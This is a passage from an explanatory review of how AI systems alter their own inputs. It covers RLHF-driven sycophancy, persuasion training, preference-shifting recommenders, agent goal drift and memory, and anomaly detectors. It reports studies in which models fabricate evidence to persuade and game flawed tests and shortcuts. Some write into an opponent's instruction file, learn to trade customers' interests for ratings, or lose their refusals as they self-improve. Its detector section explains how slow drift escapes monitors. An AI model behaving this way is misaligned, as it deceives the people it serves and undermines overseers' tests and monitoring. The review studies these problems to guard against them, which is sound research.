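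OpenAI's automated tests before launch found no problems. People also appeared to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts. The release finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to restore the old version on 28 April.

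An A/B test that decides which model ships is an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues warned about, though it runs slowly and compares few candidates. Selecting models by approval favours whatever raises approval, including flattery, so this test was poorly suited to catching the problem.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how optimisation makes a mild bias toward agreement much larger. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the chatbot to score well with it. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the answer's reward and β is now the strength of the optimisation.

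Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and that agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting the mistake earns 0. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 54%, and β = 2 raises it to 76%. If the model is confident of the facts and agrees only 1% of the time, β = 1 raises the rate to just 3%. As with the Price equation, the change depends on the covariance between the behaviour and the reward.

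Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scored reply from more and more samples made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

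They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since people who hold a mistaken belief will prefer an answer that shares it. A thumbs-up button collects ratings this way. OpenAI's account fits that explanation but doesn't test it, because the update changed several things at once.

None of this requires users to change, and OpenAI's account includes no measurement of whether they did. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Training on longer-term feedback would help if users eventually tired of the flattery, but if they came to depend on it, the training would reward that dependence.

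### Rewarding a change of mind

Some training directly rewards changing a person's mind. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another language model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability. The whole objective is an auto-induced shift, since each argument is meant to change the juror that responds to the next one.

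Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check which claims the prosecutor had made up. With a juror who began with a 10% chance of convicting, the smallest model raised that chance by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one a game to more than six. For example, in an 1804 murder trial that followed a ghost scare in Hammersmith, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The fabrication carried over to two settings the models had not trained in, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

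Across 8,800 games, logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but so were fabrication and pressure, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Fabrication was not always deliberate. When Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether the evidence supported them, models from later in training were worse at recognising that the claims were invented.

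The juror was a language model that couldn't look anything up, leave or ask a colleague, so the results give little evidence of how easily a person would be convinced. They do show what a model learns when it is rewarded for changing minds and the listener can't check its claims. The results also concern beliefs, where a fabricated claim is plainly wrong. When a system changes what somebody wants, there may be no evidence list to check the change against.

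### Judging a change in preferences

One objection to this research is that every recommender influences people, as do newspaper editors, bookshop windows and friends. If any influence counted as a fault, no feed would be acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper accepts that every recommender influences people but draws the opposite conclusion, that whoever chooses a recommender is also choosing an influence and should find out what it is. This reply seems right, though incomplete. It compares feeds with one another instead of asking whether a feed influences people, and a news site can act only on that comparison.

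Kasirzadeh and Evans's test supports a narrower complaint, about systems that would recommend something else if they couldn't change people. A recommender that shows somebody opera because they like opera passes the test, even if they end up liking it more. One that shows left-wing users right-wing articles to harden their views fails. But a system can pass the test and still have harmful side effects. A myopic recommender might narrow people's tastes without being rewarded for it, and the harm to them would be the same.

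Neither reply settles which changes are good. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first conspiracy video at −100 and each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him the videos totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

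If the recommender showed the user opera instead of conspiracy videos, and opera bored him at first but delighted him later, the arithmetic would be the same, but we would probably judge the influence differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal description of a situation may not contain enough information to determine which influence is acceptable.

Shortening the horizon protects Bob, but it isn't a general solution. Clickbait earns a click now and costs the user's trust later, so a myopic recommender will choose it and one that plans further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person gets to judge:

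| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to change people so that they approve more, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Objections from before the change don't count |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock people into old views |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people develop beyond that |
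| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at this moment, with no thought for later | It can still favour clickbait, and makes a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the values |
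| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person that could arise | Often only doing nothing satisfies everyone |

Ordinary training on human feedback resembles the final-reward objective because people rate an answer after reading it. A persuasive answer can therefore get a higher rating by changing the rater's views, even when the system plans only one step ahead.

The initial-reward objective is less safe than it looks, because a system that always serves the original person can still gain by changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he became.

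Unambiguous desirability avoids this by requiring that every version of the person, including those the system could create, would rate its policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Bob's two versions disagree about conspiracy videos, so the system has to leave him alone. But tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to change people, and this rule could stop a tutor from teaching a pupil who hates mathematics now but would later be grateful for the lessons. Carroll and colleagues think there may be no correct objective here, but they are cautiously optimistic that a system could still make acceptable trade-offs, because people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count.

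## Language-model agents that read their own past output

A chatbot changes its later inputs mainly through the person who reads its answers, but an agent built on a language model can do so without that person, because much of what it reads next is its own earlier writing or the results of its earlier actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* defines such an agent as a system that receives a broad goal from a person, splits it into smaller tasks, acts through tools such as a web browser, observes the results, updates its plan and repeats. People check on such an agent far less often than it acts.

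The model inside the agent retains nothing between steps. A surrounding program assembles a new prompt each time. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) list the usual ingredients: conversation history, retrieved documents, stored memories, tool results, and messages from people or other agents. Everything the model reads at one step is its context. Here is a run in which an agent has to repair a program that fails a test:

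1. The context holds only the instructions and the task. The model replies with a request to run the tests.
2. The surrounding program runs them and adds both the request and the results to the context. The model reads everything again and asks for the file that handles dates.
3. The model edits that file and writes that the time zones were wrong.
4. The next test results come from a program that the agent has altered. Its diagnosis, right or wrong, sits beside them in the context.
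5. When the context is nearly full, the surrounding program asks the model for a summary and deletes the rest. The agent now has only its own account of the first fifty steps.
6. The agent saves a lesson, "check time zones first", to a file that it will read at the start of later tasks.

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from beginning to end, but its inputs change, mostly because of its own actions. This is covariate shift, and an early mistake can compound as it did for the cloned driver.

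An agent's output can return to it through four channels:

| Channel | What comes back | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The agent's own messages and tool requests | Until the run ends or the program deletes them |
| Outside world | Altered files, test results, people's reactions | Until somebody reverses the change, if that is possible |
| Persistent memory | Notes, summaries and records of past tasks | From one task to the next |
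| Self-modification | Tools, workflows or weights that the agent produced | Until somebody replaces them |

When a language-model agent reads its own past output, its inputs may drift by accident, or the agent may steer them because doing so raises a score. The score doesn't have to come from training, since an agent that can read its test results or customer ratings can adapt to them during use.

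### The context window

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using agents that managed a fund in a simulated stock market. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Stocks that served this goal were bad for the competing goal of maximising profit.

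The drift score compares an agent's test run with a run in which nothing disturbs it. An agent that puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test run scores 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 random seeds.

In one setting, emails and news stories urged the agent toward the rival goal without ordering it to switch. Four models from 2024, all told to maximise profit, scored between 0.51 and 0.93. An extra instruction to pursue only profit and ignore emissions lowered the scores significantly. The researchers wrote the emails, so this is mostly external shift, except that an agent that had started buying the wrong stocks also received news stories praising its strategy.

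A second setting depends more on the agent's own past. The agent first pursues profit for a fixed number of steps, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions. It then has to switch back by itself, with a context full of its own profit-seeking trades. Drift increased with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it only failed to sell a few stocks from the first phase.

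To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase. When they used a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions explains little of it. When they kept the messages that the agent received but replaced its replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The models seem to continue whatever pattern their earlier replies set, even a meaningless one. Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations between this test's results and the original ones were not statistically significant.

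This kind of copying preserves drift better than it creates it. Suppose an agent copies the action from a random earlier step half the time and follows its instructions otherwise. If it starts out obedient, it stays obedient, because it has nothing else to copy. If its history consists of 16 steps of profit-seeking and its instructions now call for something else, it has a 50% chance of seeking profit on the next step and still a 39% chance ten steps later. With 64 steps of profit-seeking, the chance ten steps later is 47%.

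Results for newer models are consistent with this. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models from 2025 under pressure in the same market, and almost none drifted over 30 steps. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. A company creates the same situation when it passes a long task from a cheap model to a better one.

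Menon and colleagues also tested models that read their own past output, rather than another model's as in the takeover test. Each model maximised profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually did too.

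Drift also depends on the environment. When agents sorted a queue of emergency patients instead of trading stocks, most models recovered from the drift in an inherited transcript. In all these experiments the drift was accidental, since no score rewarded the agent for abandoning its goal.

### The outside world

In-context reward hacking is when a model exploits flawed feedback during use, with no change to its weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, credit the idea to 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues and by McKee-Reid and colleagues. In earlier research, models trained on a series of tasks they could cheat at went on to worse cheating, such as editing their own reward function. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reported that models including GPT-4o and o1-preview could learn to game a task without such training, just by reflecting on their previous attempts in context.

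Chen and colleagues studied a milder case, in which the model can change its program but not the tests. They planted wrong tests among the right ones. In one example, a model's first program passed every correct test, including 16 hidden from the model, and failed the two wrong ones. The surrounding program gave the model one of these failures as feedback. The model rewrote its program to satisfy the wrong test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests.

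This change raised the visible score in the next test report. It is harder to tell whether the model made the change to raise its score, because a model that gives more weight to the test than to the task description would make the same edit while trying to write a correct program. Both open and proprietary models abandoned correct programs in this way. Training on data with planted errors made models more resistant, but Chen and colleagues still consider the problem serious.

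A wrong program does limited damage here, because the model can write a correct one on the next attempt. Chen and colleagues call such tasks one-step recoverable. An agent that deletes files or sends emails can't always undo its mistakes.

A clearer case of steering comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which planted shortcuts in text games and automatically recorded when a model used one. In the two-player games, one shortcut was a file that the opponent would read on every turn. An agent that writes to this file can influence the opponent's moves, which are the agent's next inputs. Seven of the twelve models never wrote to it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31% of its three-game runs.

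Agents succeeded by winning, so an agent could gain by steering its opponent. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open files out of curiosity, but curiosity is a weaker explanation for writing into an opponent's instructions.

### Memory that outlasts a task

Roth and colleagues also had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with the full record of earlier games in their context. A file elsewhere in the environment contained the answer. They ran GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 times each. These models often needed several games to find the file, but after reading it once, they almost always read it again in later games. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never used the file in this set-up.

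The shortcut wins the game at once, so the score rewards it, and even an agent with a short horizon would take it. Roth and colleagues call the behaviour addictive. A simpler explanation is that the first use leaves the file's location in the agent's record, which makes the second use easier. The agent may also cheat more readily in some runs than in others, and those runs would be more likely to include both a first use and a second. Giving some agents the location without letting them use the shortcut first would help separate these explanations.

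Memory can also do harm when no one rewards the harmful behaviour. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent fix software bugs for three rounds and store the strategies it learned, then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This looks like accidental drift, but the comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused it or whether any long text about coding would have done the same.

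In another of their experiments, customers rated a simulated service agent as it handled 100 rounds of requests and saved its experiences. The researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

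That result came from one model in one scenario. To test more models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had scored well before but were bad for the customer or the business. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply. Without the memories, the models made no unsafe choices. Because the researchers invented the histories, the test measures how readily a model follows a misleading memory, not how often agents form such memories by themselves.

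Prompting the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the average unsafe rate in these cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Memories also change when an agent rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts facts, from procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but a simple calculation illustrates how summarising can lose information. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with a probability of 95%, about 36% of the details survive 20 rewrites. An agent that returns to the original records each time avoids this cumulative loss, much as keeping the original data prevented model collapse.

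One safeguard that Lam and colleagues discuss is to let old memories fade. A memory's weight is

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

where Δτ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved it, η sets how fast memories fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve. With κ = 1 and η = 10 days, a memory that the agent hasn't used for 20 days has a weight of 0.14. This removes stale facts, but it protects bad habits. If the service agent recalled its refund trick every day, the trick's weight would never fall below 0.90.

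### Agents that rewrite their own parts

Some agents improve themselves by changing their own tools, workflow or weights. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where this goes wrong in ways nobody intended.

Researchers tested tool reuse by giving agents pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first write a tool that unpacks archive files, then have to unpack an archive that might contain a malicious file path, with the option of reusing the tool. Across eight models and 25 pairs, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The stored tool was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. The agents were not rewarded for insecurity, so the unsafe behavior was accidental. The figures don't separate the effect of reusing a tool from the models' general tendency to make security mistakes.

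An outer loop can change an agent's workflow. Shao and colleagues ran an optimiser for 20 rounds to find the arrangement of model calls that did best on coding problems. The starting workflow refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code, and the optimised one refused 5.6%. The optimised workflow generated three answers and tended to pick the most detailed, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful. The optimiser selected only for better code, and the loss of refusals was a side effect. Reinforcement learning can similarly strengthen traits that happen to accompany rewarded behaviour.

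An agent that trains itself changes its own weights, so it runs its own retraining loop. One system had a language model invent coding tasks, solve them and learn from the results. Shao and colleagues repeated this with small Qwen models for 200 training steps and checked the models' safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the invented tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, which operated a computer and trained on its own recent failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

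### Whether longer runs drift further

Agents now work on much longer tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues found in 2025 that the length of the tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every seven months on average since 2019 (cited by Menon and colleagues). Arike and colleagues noted the same year that a model can need to write millions of tokens to complete a task that takes a human expert an hour. Longer tasks usually need more steps, and each step adds more of the agent's own output to its context.

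Suppose an agent's instructions take up 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 300 tokens of the model's own text and 700 tokens of tool results. After ten steps, the model's text makes up 25% of the context and the instructions 17%. After 100 steps, the shares are 29% and 2%. The model's share stays below 30% however many steps the agent takes, but more and more of the tool results will describe files that the agent has edited. If the program running the agent then replaces everything after the instructions with a 5,000-token summary written by the model, the model's share rises to 71%.

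Agents don't necessarily drift more when their own past output makes up a larger share of their input, but *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) predicts that they do in systems where several agents work together. In Rath's simulations, a stability index falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 later, and agents that have drifted complete 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The simulations consist of 847 artificial workflows that imitate the behaviour of models such as GPT-4, and the "observation windows" of up to 18 months are also simulated time. The results therefore depend on the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence that real agents decline at this rate.

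In measurements on real models, however, drift did not keep growing. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite a passage eight times under fixed rules, such as an academic tone and a word limit, while the user kept asking for something more casual. At each turn they compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, given the same history, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Each model's divergence fluctuated around its own level, which they call a context equilibrium, instead of climbing. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminding three models of the goal lowered their average divergence by 6–12%.

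The equilibrium estimate comes from fitting the change in divergence from one turn to the next as a + b·D, where D is the current divergence. The equilibrium is where this change is zero, at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives an equilibrium of 14.8. The next turn's divergence is then about 15.5 − 0.05·D, so it hardly depends on the current one. This counts against divergence steadily accumulating, but the same result would appear if each turn were independent noise around a fixed average, with nothing pulling the model back.

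Eight turns are too few to conclude much more. With reminders, the estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly, and the fitted b for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44. Under that equation, each deviation would reverse sign and grow by a factor of 1.44 every turn, so the divergence would never settle. The reference model also reads the same history, so it could inherit the drift, as some of Menon and colleagues' models did. The divergence would then stay steady while both models moved away from the goal.

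Rath recommends testing agents over hundreds of interactions before deployment. The best support for this is Shao and colleagues' service agent, which would have passed a 50-round test.

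## What anomaly detectors see when the system caused the change

A test that ends after 50 rounds can't detect a change that begins after 60, so operators also monitor systems in use. Whether an anomaly detector responds to a change the system caused depends mostly on what the detector compares. Some detectors score single inputs, some compare whole batches of inputs, and some check whether each new state was the expected result of the last action.

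### Inputs, populations and transitions

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) presents a framework for testing detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data unlike the training data, on the records of reinforcement learning agents. Several of the detectors it describes score one state at a time. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state lies from the average normal state, allowing for how much each quantity usually varies and which quantities vary together. If a robot normally leans forward when it runs and stands upright when it is still, running upright gives a large distance, even though its speed and posture are each ordinary. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress normal states and rebuild them. Its score is the rebuilding error, so it can miss an abnormal state that it happens to rebuild well.

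Suppose a news site has ten types of reader, each making up a tenth of the audience. A detector scores each reader as −log p, where p is the share of that type in the reference data, so every reader scores log 10, or about 2.3. The recommender then drives away nine of the types, much as the audience of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site shrank to almost a single type. Each remaining reader still scores 2.3, so no threshold on this score can separate the new audience from the old one.

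If some types were initially more common than others, the scores can even fall. Say one type made up half of the reference audience and ten others made up 5% each. The average score drops from 1.84 to 0.69 when only the most common type is left, so the audience looks more normal than before. Surprise-minimising agents are rewarded for causing this kind of change.

A test on the whole population detects the shrinking audience at once. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution p₁ from the old one p₀ is

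D = Σ p₁ · log(p₁/p₀)

Only one type is left, so the sum has a single term, 1 × log(1/0.1), which is again log 10. The result is in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Under the old mix, five readers in a row of the same type turn up by chance about once every 11,000 readers. Under the new mix, all readers are of the same type, so a rule that raises an alarm at five in a row would catch the change within five readers.

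Monitors of this sort are common in industry, but not all of them look at the inputs. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes distribution-based tests, which compare the data themselves, from error-rate-based tests, which raise an alarm when a model's mistakes become significantly more frequent. Error-rate tests are poorly suited to auto-induced shift. If a recommender's accuracy rises from 75% to 87% because its hard-to-predict readers have left, its error rate falls and the test raises no alarm.

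Transition detectors use the agent's actions as well. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) works in three steps:

1. Several neural networks learn from normal runs to predict a range of next states, given the current state and action.
2. While the agent is in use, each network draws a few candidate next states from its range.
3. The score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest candidate.

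If a robot tries to step forward and slips sideways on ice, it may end up in an ordinary position. A single-input detector gives that position a low anomaly score, but PEDM gives the transition a high one because none of its networks predicted it.

| What the detector scores | What it compares the score with | Changes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One input | Normal inputs | Ordinary inputs that arrive in new proportions |
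| A batch of inputs | An earlier batch | Changes too small or slow to stand out from sampling noise |
| The model's error rate | Its earlier error rate | Changes that make prediction easier |
| One transition | The next state a model predicts | Predictable moves into unfamiliar territory |

### How long a small change stays hidden

Even a detector that compares the right things needs time to tell a change from noise. The statistician Gary Lorden worked out the basic trade-off in 1971. Much of Lorden's early research on detecting changes came from work with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount in *Beyond boundaries* (2024). When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is about

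delay ≈ log γ / D

γ is the average number of steps between false alarms when nothing has changed, and D is the divergence of the new distribution from the old. Lorden measured the worst-case delay over all possible histories before the change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reports Lai's later result, which puts the same limit on a less pessimistic measure of delay.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. After the change, each observation supplies D nats on average. A detector allowed only one false alarm in γ steps must collect log γ nats before it stops, so it needs log γ / D observations.

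The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, collects the evidence in just this way. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. It keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)))

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Inputs that are likelier under the new distribution push the total up and the rest pull it down, but never below zero, so a long normal period does not build up a debt that would delay the alarm. CUSUM reaches Lorden's limit as false alarms become rarer, provided that its designer knew both distributions.

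For the news site, limiting false alarms to one every 10,000 readers requires log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, of evidence. Each reader supplies 2.3 nats, so the formula gives four readers. Direct counting agrees with this. An operator who knew in advance which type would take over could raise the alarm after four readers of that type in a row and would get a false alarm about every 11,000 readers.

Most changes are less drastic and take longer to detect. If an input follows a bell curve and its average moves by μ standard deviations, the divergence is μ²/2. At the same false-alarm rate, the formula gives a delay of about 18 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and about 1,840 for a shift of a tenth of one. The formula is a limit for a fixed change as false alarms become ever rarer, so the best delay at a given false-alarm rate can be shorter. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in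 Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) gives more exact expressions, which put the best delays at about 15 and 600 steps. Depending on the calculation, the smaller shift takes roughly 40 to 100 times as long to detect.

A system that changes its inputs slowly therefore sets its own detection delay, whether or not anything in its training rewarded slowness. Suppose the average moves by a fixed amount at every step, and a detector tuned to exactly that drift needs the same 9.2 nats. The evidence per step grows as the average moves away, which gives these rough figures:

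| Drift per step (standard deviations) | Steps before the alarm | Distance the average has moved by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 381 | 0.4 |

The slowest drift continues for twenty times as long as the fastest before the detector raises an alarm, but the distribution has shifted less by then. If the detector's reference data stay fixed, drifting more slowly delays detection without allowing a larger total shift.

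Many operators keep updating the reference data their detector compares new inputs with. Patients grow older and news stories come and go, so a detector that still used its first month of data would keep raising alarms about external shifts. But updating the reference can hide a slow drift. Suppose a detector compares the latest 100 inputs with the 1,000 before them, while the average drifts by 0.0001 standard deviations per step. The averages of the two batches then differ by about 0.055 standard deviations, roughly half the ordinary sampling noise in such a comparison. After 50,000 steps, the average has moved by five standard deviations and the detector has not flagged the drift. With a large fixed reference, the gap would have reached four times the noise after about 4,000 steps.

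Real detectors also take much longer than the theoretical delay, because they aren't given the new distribution in advance. Itkin measured this gap for hallucinations, passages in which a language model states things that its source documents don't support. Each token the model writes is added to its input, so an unsupported statement changes that input too. Itkin's detectors received 33 measurements per token, which together carried an estimated 3.5 nats. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens.

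The best detectors, recurrent neural networks that carry information forward from token to token, caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to do so. Counting the misses raised the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. An unsupported passage lasted about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often came when the passage was ending. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the learned score, which used only about 22% of the information in the measurements. The 3.5-nat estimate is uncertain because it assumes independent, bell-shaped measurements, and a CUSUM detector built on that assumption took 41 tokens.

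Itkin also cites Snel and colleagues, who found that detectors recognise the first token of a hallucination fairly well, with an AUROC near 0.8, but do little better than chance on the tokens that follow. One plausible reason is that the later tokens agree with the text before them, which now includes the false statement.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of detectors for systems that act. It covers a moon lander, a swinging two-part pendulum, three simulated walking or running robots, and the game Breakout. The researchers trained ten policies for each task and froze them. They fitted fifteen detectors to normal runs, set each threshold so that about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm, and started an anomaly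 a third of the way through each test run.

The main comparison used the four anomalies that the researchers could control properly in all six environments: noisy sensor readings, missing readings, a sudden jump in all readings, and an actuator that sticks. These are the results for seven of the detectors:

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Transitions, forward and backward | 0.958 | 11.1 |
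| Forward reconstruction error | Transitions | 0.911 | 11.8 |
| PEDM | Transitions | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| State autoencoder | Single states | 0.861 | 30.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Single states | 0.827 | 53.1 |
| Occupancy | Single pairs of state and action | 0.862 | 59.9 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviations of the state | 0.740 | 182.5 |

The paper introduces a detector called ACTI, which uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current one, and the other predicts the current state from the next. The score measures how far the difference between the two models' fits departs from its usual value at that point in a run, averaged over the last 20 steps. Mittag and colleagues recommend a version without the backward model, which raised alarms about two steps sooner with no significant difference in AUROC.

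The delays need careful interpretation because a 5% alarm rate is high. A program that ignored its inputs and raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would "detect" any anomaly after 20 steps on average, and ACTI is only about twice as fast. The Mahalanobis distance separates normal from abnormal states, as its AUROC shows, but it is slower, probably because its alarms come in clusters with long gaps between them. Operators who could tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000 steps would need much higher thresholds, so they would wait longer with every detector.

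CUSUM is optimal in theory when it adds up exact likelihood ratios for two known distributions. The benchmark's version instead adds up how far each state reading is from its average. A robot's readings vary all the time for ordinary reasons, which helps explain CUSUM's low ranking. Itkin's Gaussian CUSUM was slow for a similar reason.

Mittag and colleagues also corrected a flaw in how researchers usually grade such detectors. Many scores rise during a normal run, for instance when a lander nears the ground and its movements become harder to predict. Comparing scores from before and after an anomaly starts therefore credits the detector for a rise that would have happened anyway. Matched-time evaluation instead pairs each anomalous run with a normal run that has the same random seed, and compares their scores at the same step.

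The correction matters. When the researchers marked a false "start" in runs where nothing went wrong, eight of the fifteen detectors significantly distinguished the steps before it from those after it. In their earlier test on the moon lander alone, matched-time evaluation lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

The twin estimates what the inputs would have been without the anomaly. This works well for faults that come from outside the system, but it would not work for auto-induced shift. The twin runs the same policy, so if that policy steers toward an unusual state, the twin goes there too and the comparison does not reveal the change. The reference data have the same weakness because they come from the frozen policy's own runs, so any steering the policy had already learned counts as normal.

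Some anomalies qualified in only a few environments, and two of them illustrate the blind spots described above. In one, the agent's recorded readings lagged a few steps behind. On the moon lander, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.504, no better than chance, because delayed readings are still ordinary readings. ACTI reached about 0.68. In the other, the lander's movements became larger than normal. ACTI's AUROC was 0.805 when the change was sudden and 0.724 when it built up over 200 steps.

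### Predictable moves into unfamiliar territory

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways an agent can end up outside its training distribution. In the state-based case, the agent reaches states that were rare in training or where the outcome of any action is highly uncertain. In the environment-based case, the environment responds to the agent's actions differently than in training, for example because friction has changed. They note that earlier transition detectors, including PEDM, miss the state-based case.

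Auto-induced shift in a robot is usually state-based, since the policy changes where the robot goes but not the physics. If a robot walks steadily toward the edge of a cliff, a good transition model predicts each step accurately, so its error may stay low until the robot falls. In a recommender, auto-induced shift can look environment-based. If the system's record of a reader omits the reader's tastes, and those tastes have changed, the same recorded state and the same article now lead to a different click.

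Mittag and colleagues built their occupancy detector for the cliff problem. It pairs each state with the action the agent took there and measures the pair's Mahalanobis distance from the pairs in normal runs. Including the action helps in some cases that a state detector would miss. For example, if a factory owner who has always replaced worn machines stops doing so, a worn machine is still a familiar state, but "worn, and not replaced" is a new pair.

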